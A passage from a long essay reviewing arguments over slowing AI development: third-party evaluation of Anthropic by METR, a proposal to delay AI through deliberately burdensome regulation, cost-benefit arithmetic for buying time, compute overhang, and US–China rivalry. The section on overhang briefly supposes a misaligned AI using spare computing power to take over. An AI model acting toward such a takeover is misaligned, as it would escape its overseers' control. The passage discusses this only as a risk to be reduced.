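The published results show both the value of this access and its limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed an early warning threshold. However, Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted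 most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study that Barnes co-authored, reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

In September, before these reports came out, Gyges (2026) had flatly answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR had too few staff, that its people had close social ties to Anthropic's, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it granted. METR had acknowledged such ties and that it worked in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted company employees. Barnes's team was already there in 2022.

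METR has publicly questioned Anthropic's risk report, which is evidence against the charge that METR is too close to the company. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei wanted evaluators to check whether companies kept their commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment, but he did not include stopping a training run or a release among their duties. Barnes's 2022 plan also left that decision to the companies, which were to commit themselves in advance.

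### Public opinion

Grace also wanted to warn the general public. She expected widespread condemnation of dangerous AI work to affect job choices, company policies and national laws, and to deter even some researchers who did not share the concern. Her suggestions included demonstrations, television appearances, opinion pieces, science fiction, and help for people who were already worried and wanted to organise.

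Shah feared that a less accurate demonstration would spread most widely and then dominate the debate. A reader returning to his comment in January 2024 thought events were proving him right. As far as they could tell, educated left-leaning people online now believed that AI art was bad, that the real danger was capitalism, and that talk of extinction was hype from an industry that wanted to shape its own regulation.

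Another comment proposed that campaigners say that companies are trying to build something smarter than people, that experts disagree about whether this is safe, and that an unnecessary delay would be a much smaller mistake than extinction. Campaigners could defend that message without winning a technical argument, such as one about how RLHF works.

### Borlaug's plan for burdensome regulation

In Grace's list, governments could slow AI mainly by regulating the production and trade of chips, to limit the computing power available for it. Borlaug had a more elaborate plan for governments. *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* notes that rich countries often hold up useful things, such as new housing, through rules that benefit almost nobody. Borlaug wanted to delay AI deliberately with similar rules, and to get them passed by campaigning on harms other than human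 extinction.

- Lobbyists would get the United States government to set up a committee on "AI bias and public welfare". Companies would need its approval to deploy practically any state-of-the-art model, much as medical record systems have to comply with health privacy law.
- A publicity campaign would present AI as racist and as a threat to jobs. Borlaug imagined a television interview with the family of a man who had lost his job to AI, turned to fentanyl and died. People whom AI had harmed would testify before lawmakers.
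- Academics would have to show an ethics board that their systems would do no harm before they could publish. Universities would add requirements after every embarrassment, and campaigners would publicly shame those that refused.
- Think tanks would write papers on badly designed AI for congressional staff, stressing harm to whatever groups each representative already cared about. Campaigners would use every accident to press for tighter rules.
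- Effective altruists from China, preferably with high-level connections in the Communist Party, would work for similar measures there.

Borlaug expected other countries to follow an American example, because governments had tended to copy one another's rules during the COVID pandemic. Companies would need the committee's approval to deploy models but not to train them, so a company with enough money could have kept building more powerful systems for its own use.

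Readers immediately objected to the dishonesty. One warned that a group known for supporting regulation for reasons it did not believe would lose people's trust and weaken the norms that kept its opponents honest too. Another hated the idea of misrepresenting the community's concerns but saw a partial solution. Bias and unemployment were real problems, so campaigners could raise them sincerely as long as they did not pretend to have no other worries.

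Others expected the plan to make AI a partisan issue. If the public linked AI safety with left-wing causes, a backlash against those causes might hurt AI safety too. One commenter wanted to recruit conservatives as well and drafted a speech attacking Silicon Valley elites, but recognized that as soon as one side opposed something, the other would start to defend it.

The plan might also harm the research it was supposed to buy time for. One commenter, who was quite willing to accept ruthless politics, thought people who understood the real problem had to be in charge. Otherwise, alignment researchers would be tempting targets for the new rules, established companies would learn to look safe without being safe, and new alignment organisations would be very hard to start. Another reader worried that companies' alignment teams would end up spending their time on compliance.

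Borlaug's evidence included Germany, which was closing its nuclear power stations during an energy crisis and burning coal instead. A reader used this example against Borlaug, arguing that if AI corresponds to electricity generation in general, Germany shows bad rules holding back one form of a technology and favouring another that is more dangerous but less visibly so.

Grace considered a related worry, that regulators who did not understand advanced AI would make the wrong rules. She answered that slowing something down takes far less understanding than making it work well, because there are many more ways to go wrong than to go right. She wrote that ignorant regulation unintentionally slows whole industries all the time, and that people can hold back genetic engineering by disliking it, without knowing how it works.

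This is a good argument for the first of her three kinds of slowing, slower progress overall, but a much weaker one for the other two. Moving effort from riskier to safer work, or halting one category until someone can show it is safe, requires regulators to tell the categories apart, and the German example shows what can happen when they get this wrong.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, thought Borlaug's plan was unnecessary. He expected most people to dislike the idea of AI transforming their lives and to demand regulation once they thought it was close. They would have time to notice, because AI would become more powerful over several years in public. He also thought governments would find it fairly easy to regulate AI at first, because progress depended on ever larger computing budgets, large supercomputers were hard to hide, and only a few manufacturers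 made the chips.

Barnett expected some regulation anyway, so he cared most about its quality, and he feared that bad rules adopted early would be hard to replace. He was writing about a year after Borlaug, when the public reaction to ChatGPT was already visible, so regulation was easier to predict than it would have been in July 2022.

By then Borlaug had changed position too. In a comment on the old essay, Borlaug now preferred requiring new systems to pass a set of safety tests and to be reasonably interpretable, meaning that people can work out how they reach their outputs. If enough people came to accept the danger, Borlaug eventually wanted a hard cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model as well. These rules would address the danger Borlaug actually feared, so campaigners could argue for them honestly. The cap would also restrict training directly, which the 2022 committee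 would not have done.

Borlaug wanted the cap to fall over time to make up for improvements in algorithms. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of capability every year. A fixed cap would allow more capable systems each year, so the cap would have to halve annually to hold capability constant. After five years it would be about 3% of its original level, and would restrict many organisations that could never have afforded the original training runs. Barnett thought AI would be easy to regulate partly because inspectors could watch only the largest supercomputers, but that would no longer be enough to enforce the cap.

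## What a delay is worth and whether it can backfire

Most of these measures would delay AGI by months or a few years at best, and the people working on them would have less time for alignment research. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued in their first essay that this was a good trade, because delaying AGI by a year gives every alignment researcher another year to work on the problem, while someone who spends a year on research adds only their own work.

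They assumed that AGI would probably arrive in 5 to 15 years. They also assumed that alignment was hard, so systems were unlikely to turn out aligned by default and current approaches would probably fail, and that past attempts to buy time were much less ambitious than the situation called for. They therefore wanted 40 to 60% of alignment researchers to work on buying time, up from about 20%, and 20 to 40% of community-builders, who mostly recruit new alignment researchers, up from about 10%.

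One commenter thought the essay's definition was so broad that close to half of alignment researchers already met it. Most safety staff at AI companies, for example, can help persuade their employers not to release unsafe systems. If the commenter was right, the essay proposed very little change in the number of researchers who met it.

### How much delay one person has to cause

A commenter called Emrik put the argument into symbols. Suppose *p* people each do an average of *x* alignment work per year, and AGI is *n* years away. Someone who sticks to research contributes *x* × *n*. If the same person instead delays AGI by *m* years, all *p* people get *m* more years to work, so the contribution is *x* × *m* × *p*. Delaying AGI is therefore better when *m* × *p* is greater than *n*. With 300 researchers and ten years left, *m* has to be more than 10/300 of a year, which is about 12 days,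 or a little over one day of delay for each year of effort.

A rough calculation by Larsen and colleagues suggested that each hour a researcher spent on delaying AI would yield 1.5 to 5 hours of alignment research, adjusted for quality. They were still revising the calculation when they published the essay, and did not show how they did it.

Linch, replying to Akash on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly agreed but also had a strong intuition to the contrary. With 30,000 capabilities researchers to 300 in alignment, buying time would be on average 100 times less efficient than direct alignment work. Suppose that the speed of AI progress is proportional to the number of capabilities researchers, and that someone spends a year getting one of them to stop work for a year. AGI then arrives 1/30,000 of a year, or about 18 minutes, later. All 300 alignment researchers gain those 18 minutes, which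 add up to 300/30,000 = 0.01 researcher-years, whereas a year of direct work would have added 1.

To break even, the same person would have to stop 100 capabilities researchers for a year. That would slow the field by one part in 300, which is also Emrik's threshold. The two commenters therefore agreed on how much a successful delay was worth but not on how hard it was to cause one.

Emrik thought the number of people on the other side didn't matter, since it affects the chances of direct research and of delay equally. Linch replied that capabilities researchers had no reason to resist alignment research, and that the major companies would install free software that made any system safe. But asking them not to build AGI goes against their interests, Linch argued, and the more people have a stake in building it, the harder they are to persuade. Emrik granted this, but pointed out that in a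 larger field, good arguments can also reach more people and regulation has more to act on.

Few people could talk 100 researchers out of their jobs every year. But some proposals aim to change decisions that affect a whole company or the whole field. If a safety test makes the leading companies wait for a month, 300 alignment researchers gain 25 researcher-years. If the test was certain to work, a team of 25 could spend a year developing it and break even. If it had a 10% chance of working, the team could have only two or three members to break even.

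Persuading a capabilities researcher to move into alignment also has a much larger effect than persuading them to stop. A year in alignment adds a full researcher-year there, on top of the 0.01 from leaving capabilities, so one average convert is enough to make up for a year spent on outreach. Another commenter thought enlarging the alignment field was easier than delaying AI, because the field was small enough to double, while a delay required many companies to hold back from something profitable.

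Linch's headcounts were guesses. Max Clarke thought that perhaps 30 people were really advancing alignment and 3,000 capabilities. The ratio is the same as Linch's, but Clarke found these numbers more encouraging because the other 270 of the 300 alignment researchers could try to influence the 3,000. Each would have about 11 people to influence and would give up little useful research. Counting all 300 alignment researchers but only 3,000 capabilities researchers lowers the break-even point from 100 people to 10.

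### The best researchers and the median one

Larsen and colleagues believed that the best alignment researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median. A delay is then worth more, because it also gives the best researchers more time. Suppose ten of the 300 alignment researchers are each worth 100 median researchers. The field then does as much work as 1,290 median researchers, and a median researcher breaks even by stopping about 23 capabilities researchers for a year, while one of the top ten would have to stop more than 2,300.

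| Assumption | Gain from stopping one capabilities researcher for a year | Number to stop per year to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 300 alignment researchers, 30,000 in capabilities | 0.01 researcher-years | 100 |
| 30 and 3,000 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 300 and 3,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 300 and 30,000, with ten alignment researchers worth 100 each | 0.043 | 23 for a median researcher |

So they wanted the most promising people to stay in research and others to buy time. They thought 6 to 12 months of work often showed whether someone had a reasonable chance of being among the best. But they admitted that this was extremely hard to tell within the top 10% of junior researchers, so some people who followed their advice would probably have been better off ignoring it.

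Emrik suspected that people might differ just as much in their ability to buy time, because it depends on social influence, and people with influence find it easier to get more. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, doubted that the essay would attract the right people. He thought it mostly reinvented AI strategy and governance under a new name, and that anyone who learned from a forum post in late 2022 that those subjects were important was unlikely to be good at them.

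The calculations above also leave out the risk of doing harm. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, considered buying time one of the best things he personally could do, but he expected the world to get a lot worse if many people took the essay's advice. He thought that telling people how powerful and dangerous AGI will be mostly makes them want to help build it. By the same calculation, someone who accidentally brings AGI a day closer takes a day away from each of the 300 alignment researchers.

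Clarke thought technical research was safer in this respect, because failed outreach can make mainstream researchers unwilling to cooperate later. But another commenter replied that alignment research had often ended up advancing capabilities, and gave OpenAI as the main example.

### Why time near the end may be worth more

The November essay distinguished ordinary time from end time, the extra time people gain just before someone would have built AGI. In its example, a safety test stops a company just before it releases a model that would have improved itself into a transformative system.

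A reader asked how extra time could come late, since any delay moves AGI to a later date. The timing of a delay matters because it determines which systems people have while they wait. Suppose AGI would otherwise arrive in 2032. If companies slow down in 2023, it might arrive in 2033, and researchers will have spent an extra year with the systems of 2023. If companies instead halt for a year just before building AGI, it also arrives in 2033, but researchers spend the extra year with systems that are almost AGI.

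Either kind of delay gives the whole field more time, and the field grows and understands the problem better each year. A delay also lets research that has to happen in sequence get further. If ten results each take a year and each depends on the one before, the tenth will take ten years however many people join the field, so only a delay can help. In 2013, Yudkowsky expected work on Friendly AI to be like this.

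A delay has two further benefits only if it comes late, when researchers know what kind of system is going to become AGI and can design their methods for it, and may also have powerful AI assistants. This is a reason to prefer tests that stop a dangerous system at the last moment over slower publication, which mainly adds time without these benefits.

Either kind of delay helps only if alignment research continues during it. Many alignment researchers experiment on the newest models, so a halt to new models would also slow some of their work.

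### How much AI assistants might help

Larsen and colleagues found it plausible that a year of alignment research with AI assistants would be worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year in 2022. They said this would require either that the assistants help alignment more than capabilities or that people can buy time once the assistants exist.

The figure of 5 to 10 depends on how much of a researcher's work the assistants can take over. Suppose choosing and judging ideas takes a quarter of a researcher's time, and assistants do everything else instantly. The researcher then works only four times as fast. To work ten times as fast, they would have to spend no more than a tenth of their time on judgement. The pessimists of 2022 worried most about problems that nobody knew how to define properly, and judgement probably matters most for those problems.

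The same assistants also speed up capabilities research, as METR found at Anthropic. Unless someone stops companies from using them this way, they could shorten the period in which they were supposed to help. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports a significant effort to restrain AI development but rejects the view that the community should practically give up on technical safety. Within technical work, it gives the highest priority to making automated alignment researchers safe.

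### What one year could change

Grace thought that even a year or two of delay could be worth a huge effort, and only one of her reasons concerned alignment research. A year of delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and only a tiny fraction of them need to be spent usefully for the delay to matter. International relations change often, and countries that cannot cooperate this year may be able to next year. Public opinion can change even faster, as it did in February 2020 at the start of COVID, and a public persuaded during a one-year delay might support a longer one. She also thought that anyone who expected doom should prefer a couple of years of random events first.

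The last reason depends on how bad the starting position is. Most surprises will improve the odds if disaster is nearly certain, but they can do more harm if AGI would probably go well. International relations can also get worse during a delay, a possibility Grace omits from the second reason.

### Whether humanity would survive the wait

Some people thought that humanity would be safer if AGI arrived soon, before some other catastrophe happened. Nick Beckstead made this argument in *Differential Technological Development* (2015), written for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks. He argued that very advanced AI could be a useful tool against other global catastrophic risks, so if it came sooner and the world survived it, the world would spend less time exposed to those risks. On his simple interpretation of some survey results, speeding AI up could easily reduce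 total exposure to the most extreme risks. Grace quoted him as an example of a view she no longer heard.

A reader of Borlaug's essay calculated how large other risks would have to be to outweigh the benefit of a delay. Suppose AGI in 2030 carries a 60% chance of disaster, AGI in 2050 carries a 50% chance, and no later disaster is possible if AGI goes well. Humanity then has a 40% chance of surviving if AGI arrives in 2030. If AGI arrives in 2050, humanity must also survive the twenty years in between, so its overall chance is (1 − *q*) × 50%, where *q* is the chance of disaster from other causes in that time. This equals 40% when *q* is 20%, so waiting is worthwhile unless other causes bring more than a 20% chance of disaster in twenty years, or roughly 10% per decade. The reader knew of no other risk close to that size.

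More generally, if the chance of surviving AGI is *a* now and *b* later, waiting is better as long as *q*, the chance of disaster from other causes during the wait, is less than 1 − *a*/*b*. The reader guessed that people at MIRI would put the chance of disaster at 99% if AGI arrives in 2030 and 90% if it arrives in 2050. For them, waiting would be worthwhile unless other causes brought a 90% chance of disaster. But for someone who thinks waiting would reduce the danger from 10% to 8%, the limit is only about 2%, or about 0.1% per year, which nuclear war and engineered diseases together could much more plausibly reach.

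The calculation is therefore a good answer to Beckstead for people who see a large risk from AI and expect delay to reduce it substantially. It is less convincing for optimists. The assumption that a successful AGI would end all other dangers favors Beckstead's side, because there would be less reason to hurry if those dangers continued. But a slower path also gives people more time to misuse weaker AI systems, and that risk should be counted among the other causes.

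### Overhang

Rohin Shah commented on a draft of Grace's essay and gave overhang as his first reason for scepticism. Overhang is the computing power or know-how that builds up unused while AI development slows down or stops. Shah thought it would help a future misaligned AI take over, because chips would be faster and algorithms more efficient by then. He also feared that slowing down would mostly penalise the more safety-conscious developers, and he preferred to use his limited resources to get people to adopt good alignment techniques.

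To see how overhang could help a misaligned AI, suppose the first AGI needs all of a company's processors to run one copy. If the price of computing halves every two years and AGI is delayed by ten years, the company could run 32 copies for the same money. This could happen even if AI progress was steady after the delay. Another worry is that capabilities would jump as soon as a pause ended, because companies would immediately use the new chips.

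Whether a jump follows depends on how AI progress works. Zach Stein-Perlman described two models in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023). In one, a company that stops making its training runs bigger can later catch up to where it would have been. In the other, it resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves it two years behind. He expected the truth to lie in between. If a model of GPT-4's size trained in 2018 would have been much weaker than GPT-4, computing power alone cannot produce a full catch-up.

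Stein-Perlman noticed that whether a leading company loses its lead by pausing depends on which of the same models is right. If the company can catch up completely after the pause, it loses little. If it can only resume at the old rate, it falls behind but creates no overhang. Critics who predict both a dangerous jump and the complete loss of the lead rely on two conflicting models, although a case in between could produce a milder version of each.

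The size of the jump is also uncertain. One reader of *Against argument from overhang risk*, an essay on LessWrong, imagined a three-year pause in which the chipmaker Nvidia released three new generations of processors, each four times better than the last. The same investment would then buy 64 times as much computing power after the pause. The reader based the factor of four on the improvement from the RTX 3090 to the RTX 4090, but Nvidia released those two years apart. At that pace, chips would improve eightfold in three years. This is still a large increase, but companies that had not paused would have bought the better chips as well.

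*Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes several claims that people often conflate, including the claim that overhang makes a pause harmful and the weaker claim that it makes a pause less helpful than it first appears. The weaker claim is much easier to defend, because a pause followed by partial catch-up still delays AGI.

The first claim can be true if end time is especially valuable. Suppose that AGI is ten years away and that the last two years are end time. Developers pause for three years just before end time begins, and chips improve enough during the pause to shorten end time to one year. AGI then arrives in twelve years, and researchers have gained three ordinary years but lost one year of end time. The pause has helped if a year of end time is worth fewer than three ordinary years, but it has done harm if a year of end time is worth 5 to 10, as the November essay suggested.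 People who value end time highly therefore have the most reason to worry about overhang.

### Looking for overhang in other technologies

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), published by Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, using a database with 135 entries and 21 case studies. He was looking for a clear trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as war or regulation, and then rapid growth back to the trend because some important input had kept improving. He found no good example.

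The land speed record came closest. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947. The Second World War had diverted industry from record attempts but encouraged work on engines. Significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car set a record. The record then rose extremely fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before another pause. Heninger added that few people spent much money on such cars. If the record had mattered more, someone might have used a jet engine earlier.

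He suggested several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 the American National Academy of Sciences halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt after a conference at Asilomar the next year, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. A ban also scares away investors, as well as skilled staff, who are slow to return. And because AI companies are major customers for advanced chips, a pause in AI would probably slow progress in chips too. He concluded that after a pause AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if it resumed at all.

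A reader of the AI Impacts blog thought that AI might be an exception. Progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, which a pause stops. But if AI is limited by computing power, that will keep getting cheaper during a pause. Heninger's point about demand for chips is a partial reply, though companies also make chips for many other purposes.

On LessWrong, a reader of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* proposed the Washington naval treaty, which limited battleship building between the world wars, as an example of overhang. Aircraft improved greatly during those years, and when war came the United States built aircraft carriers quickly. The reader calculated that the carrier fleet grew more than eightfold in about four years, counting each small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one.

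Heninger looked into the example and found the available figures too unreliable to use. Taken at face value, they seemed to show overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for any other great power. Another commenter argued that the war explained the carriers, since the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan. The treaty is therefore a poor test of what happens when a pause ends in peacetime.

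Heninger's result makes overhang look less likely, but few important technologies have been temporarily halted worldwide, so he had few cases where overhang could have appeared. His strongest evidence may be that bans rarely end all at once. A sudden jump would require limits to end abruptly, and regulators could avoid that by lifting them gradually.

This reply does not defend a pause with a fixed end date. When people debated a six-month pause in 2023, many critics expected companies to spend longer than that preparing for their next big training runs anyway. The pause would then change little for companies, during it or afterward, except for whatever overhang had built up.

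### Saving the delay for later

Grace considered the possibility that people can delay AI only by a limited amount, for instance because their lead over competitors is limited. If safety research is more productive with more advanced AI, they should save the delay for later. Suppose a company has a six-month lead, and a year of research at the end of AI development is worth 5 to 10 ordinary years. Using the lead to pause at the end would then gain the equivalent of two and a half to five years of ordinary research, compared with six months if the company paused in 2022.

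A commenter on the November essay wanted it to emphasise end time much more for this reason. Slowing down immediately might use up the careful companies' lead, but standards and agreements prepared in advance would help at the end. One of Grace's readers similarly preferred to talk about laying the groundwork for a future slowdown.

This is a good objection to asking one careful company to stop early. It is weaker against measures that don't reduce anyone's lead and may even widen it, such as publishing less. The total amount of delay also isn't necessarily fixed, since campaigning for an early slowdown could win support for a later one.

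Saving the delay for later also requires someone to recognise the right moment to use it. If developers and evaluators cannot be sure when a model has crossed a warning threshold, as happened with METR and Anthropic in 2026, they could easily wait too long.

### Moving fast now for the sake of smoother progress

Grace also set out a case for speed. If developers build whatever they can as soon as they can, progress may be smoother. It would then be harder for one group to pull far ahead and gain power, and people would be less likely to trust systems that turn out to be much more capable than they expected. Spending on hardware may also be able to grow only at a certain rate, in which case pushing ahead now would slow progress later. AGI would then arrive at the same time, but people would have more time beforehand with systems that were informative but not yet catastrophic.

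Developers had room to move faster. By one estimate, the computing for a large language model's final training run cost about $40 million in April 2023, a tiny sum for companies worth around $1 trillion. On this argument, it was better for them to increase their spending while AI was still fairly weak than suddenly when it was close to AGI.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rejected the argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They saw the appeal of a world in which the smartest AIs need nearly all the available hardware, because no single discovery could then release thousands of them at once. But they thought racing ahead would be suicidal when alignment researchers were still so far from a solution.

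Smooth progress gives people more warning, but they have to act on it, and they have less time to do so if early spending brings AGI closer. The idea that fast progress now will mean slower progress later also lacks support so far, since METR still found rapid improvement in November 2026. The argument gives no date for the slowdown, so it could still come. Grace thought all these considerations could go either way.

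### Limits on computing power and better algorithms

One commenter on Grace's essay guessed that a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million would bring AGI slightly closer, because researchers who could no longer build bigger models would work on better algorithms instead. The commenter held this view weakly and admitted it was provocative.

A limit on computing power would speed up AI progress only if the extra progress in algorithms outweighed the loss of computing power. Developers already have a strong reason to look for better algorithms, because these save them money. A limit would give them another reason, but it would also prevent them from testing their ideas on large models. A limit seems more likely to slow progress by less than its supporters hoped than to speed it up.

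The naval treaty is better evidence of how people behave under a limit than it is of overhang. According to the account the LessWrong reader quoted, American designers found ways to get more performance from ships of the permitted weight, Britain exploited a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually left the treaty. The reader expected something similar from AI developers, who might, for example, connect 10 to 100 models, each small enough to be legal, into a system that could do much of what an AGI could.

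Any such methods would still be available when the limit ended, and would add to the overhang that worried Shah. The falling cap that Borlaug came to favour would offset better algorithms while it lasted. But if it were lifted suddenly, developers could use the spare computing power together with the improvements they had made under the cap.

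## The objections from rivalry and from good relations with AI companies

In August 2022 Alexander was more worried about only some developers slowing down than about overhang, which would be a problem even if they all did. He thought pressure would slow the most careful companies and let careless ones overtake them, and that American rules would leave China free to continue. He also thought a campaign against AI companies would turn friends of the AI safety community against it. Grace put a summary of his essay at the top of her list of objections to slowing AI, and answered each point.

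### AI companies that began as safety projects

Alexander began with history, writing that the AI safety community had failed to oppose AI companies and had even kept founding and investing in them.

DeepMind's founders included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, an early advocate of AI safety who had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Hassabis had said that as superintelligence came close, it might be best to stop improving the systems and study them in minute detail. He wanted the world's best mathematicians to help, and had raised the matter with one of them, Terence Tao. Alexander guessed that DeepMind had hoped to gather the field's talent under careful leaders, who could then take their time checking everything. But Google, which owned DeepMind, had been taking away its independence, and Alexander did not know whether the original ideals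 still had any influence.

Alexander found OpenAI harder to explain. Sam Altman, one of its founders, had said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but there would be great companies in the meantime. OpenAI could not claim to be preventing a race, since its creation had probably started one with DeepMind. Altman's own explanation mentioned asteroids, and Alexander responded with estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk of extinction per century at 0.0001% from asteroids and 10% from AI, 100,000 times higher. Alexander acknowledged that the argument would be stronger if "asteroids" stood for things like nuclear war and engineered plagues.

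Anthropic's founders were safety researchers who had left OpenAI to create a more careful company. They raised $580 million, mostly from rationalists and effective altruists. Alexander reported that well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had already become the kind of company it was supposed to improve on, and he expected it eventually would.

These origins gave the community unusual access to the leading companies. They are also a reason to doubt the strategy of having careful people build AGI first, because each new company gave the existing ones another competitor to worry about.

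### Whether careless companies would overtake careful ones

People in AI policy feared race dynamics, the pressure on developers to cut safety work because a rival may finish first. Alexander preferred a single team with a clear lead, which could study safety at its own pace and release nothing until it was confident. He thought a campaign to shame AI companies, modeled on climate activism, would most hurt the companies capable of feeling shame, which in 2022 he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In his view, the companies just behind them, such as Facebook and Salesforce, cared less about safety.

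He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to get superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to get it in 2044. He expected OpenAI to try whatever half-finished alignment methods existed by then, even if that took some extra time and money. Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had called warnings about the end of humanity irresponsible.

Alexander admitted that he had made up the dates. He wrote that if the real dates were 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might produce alignment methods so good that even sceptics would use them. His argument therefore depends on how far ahead the careful companies are, how much safer their caution makes the AI they build, and how much progress alignment researchers make in the meantime.

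Suppose that OpenAI's caution would lower the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points compared with Facebook's approach, and that each year of alignment research lowers it by 3 points for whoever builds AGI. If OpenAI would build AGI in 2040 and Facebook four years later, the extra research would lower the risk by only 12 points, so OpenAI would be the safer choice. Facebook would be safer if it took at least seven years longer than OpenAI, or about fourteen if it ignored half of the research.

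Larsen and colleagues thought the careful companies' caution was worth little. They estimated only about a 20% chance that OpenAI or DeepMind would use each of the safety measures on one published list if it built AGI within the next few years and nothing else changed. They thought most of the danger came from nobody having a solution to alignment. They would therefore accept a lower chance that whoever built AGI first would use a solution, or share their values, in return for a higher chance that a solution existed. Larsen considered this trade-off the strongest argument against buying time.

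The three writers guessed that the safety-conscious companies were more than six months ahead of less careful ones. A company with a six-month lead can wait six months on its own and still finish first, but not much longer. They also warned that the estimate could easily turn out wrong. If scale proved critical, a few very large projects would be in front, and slowing only the most receptive of them would probably do harm.

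For this reason they preferred measures that slow the whole field. If companies publish less, followers have to rediscover what the leaders know. Google's language model PaLM, for example, gained about 15% in speed from a technique for running parts of the network in parallel, and the three writers thought Google would have missed this gain if nobody had published the technique. Outside audits could also spread to new developers, especially if talented researchers refused to work for companies that avoided audits.

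Some of lc's readers proposed targeting the AI companies that trailed the leaders. One suggested persuading them to take safety more seriously, so that the leaders could slow down without being overtaken. Another wanted to side with American politicians who hoped to break up Meta (Facebook's owner) and Google, since smaller companies would have less money for AI. Breaking up Google would also have weakened its AI lab DeepMind, which Alexander counted among the careful companies.

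The argument about overtaking implies that a company falls behind whenever it listens to its safety staff. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that, if so, it is unclear how much those staff can achieve without regulation. Caution is unlikely to make a company much safer than its rivals unless it also slows the company down, which uses up the lead that was supposed to make the company useful.

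Facebook has not overtaken the others. Qi Ruifeng (2026) noted in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that almost all of the ten best models in a December 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But these companies stayed ahead by developing AI quickly, so we cannot infer from their success what would have happened if a campaign had slowed them.

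### Alexander's argument about China

Alexander considered whether a government could slow all the companies at once. Supporters of AI safety might join a coalition with campaigners for fair algorithms, conservatives who distrusted technology, trade unions and opponents of surveillance. Or they might win over the companies with rules that let only three big firms research AGI, provided they did it slowly and carefully. As "a sort-of-libertarian" he hated this idea, but he would have accepted it if nothing else worked. He also mentioned limits on the data companies may use for training, and safety standards like those that government-backed institutions already write for other technologies.

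He saw China as the biggest problem with all of these. American rules would not bind it, and it had called leadership in AI a cornerstone of its national security. He therefore added China in 2048 as a third choice in his question.

An agreement with China, like those on arms control or climate change, sounded extremely hard to him. When he raised this with people in AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than aligning AI, and he conceded the point. The concession does not make an agreement likely, but it matters a good deal for readers who were pessimistic about alignment, because they were already spending their careers on something they thought would probably fail.

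One of Borlaug's readers thought that getting the Chinese government to restrict its own access to such an important technology was about as hard as alignment. The reader wrote that without complete international cooperation, AI research would move to countries where alignment researchers knew almost nobody. Another commenter, on the Effective Altruism Forum, feared that if American rules let China catch up, American politicians would respond by speeding up AI development and could start a worse race than the one the rules had slowed.

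Grace thought that people who made the China argument had not considered who "we" were. They tended to plan for the United States, or for the AI safety community, as if nobody else could act. If the United States would gladly limit AI but held back for fear of China, she argued, then China would be in an excellent position to reduce the risk, because it could propose that both countries slow down and expect the United States to accept. Somebody could perhaps explain this to the right people in China. Grace had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia. Perhaps a hundred replied, and she found it much like dealing with researchers in the United States.

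Her example depends on the United States being willing to slow down, which was far from clear in 2022. Friendly replies from researchers are also weak evidence of what governments would do. But her point still holds against the argument that nobody has good options because the United States has none.

Alexander himself later questioned the idea of a race in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, using electricity as an example. Thomas Edison perhaps won the electricity race, but he only became rich. The balance of power between countries did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. If AI is a similarly normal technology, the United States would lose little by getting it slightly later than China. The China argument holds only if AI is powerful enough to give the winner lasting control over everyone else, and the community feared that nobody would be able to control a system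 that powerful.

The argument could also encourage the race it described. Years later, after a congressional commission called for an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, members of the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether their movement was partly responsible. One recalled that arguments about beating China were much more common in the community a few years earlier, and were probably the mainstream view just before ChatGPT. This member cited Alexander's 2022 essay as an example, and thought an outsider who read it could easily reach the commission's conclusion. Another member remembered the community's views differently.

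### How far behind China has been

Alexander invented dates in which China was eight years behind OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. American companies made every model that set a new record in that period.

Comparisons of test scores made the gap look even smaller for most of 2026. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's annual AI Index had found a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models. Bloomberg Intelligence used a different measure and put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% in *China narrowing AI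 gap with US* (2026).

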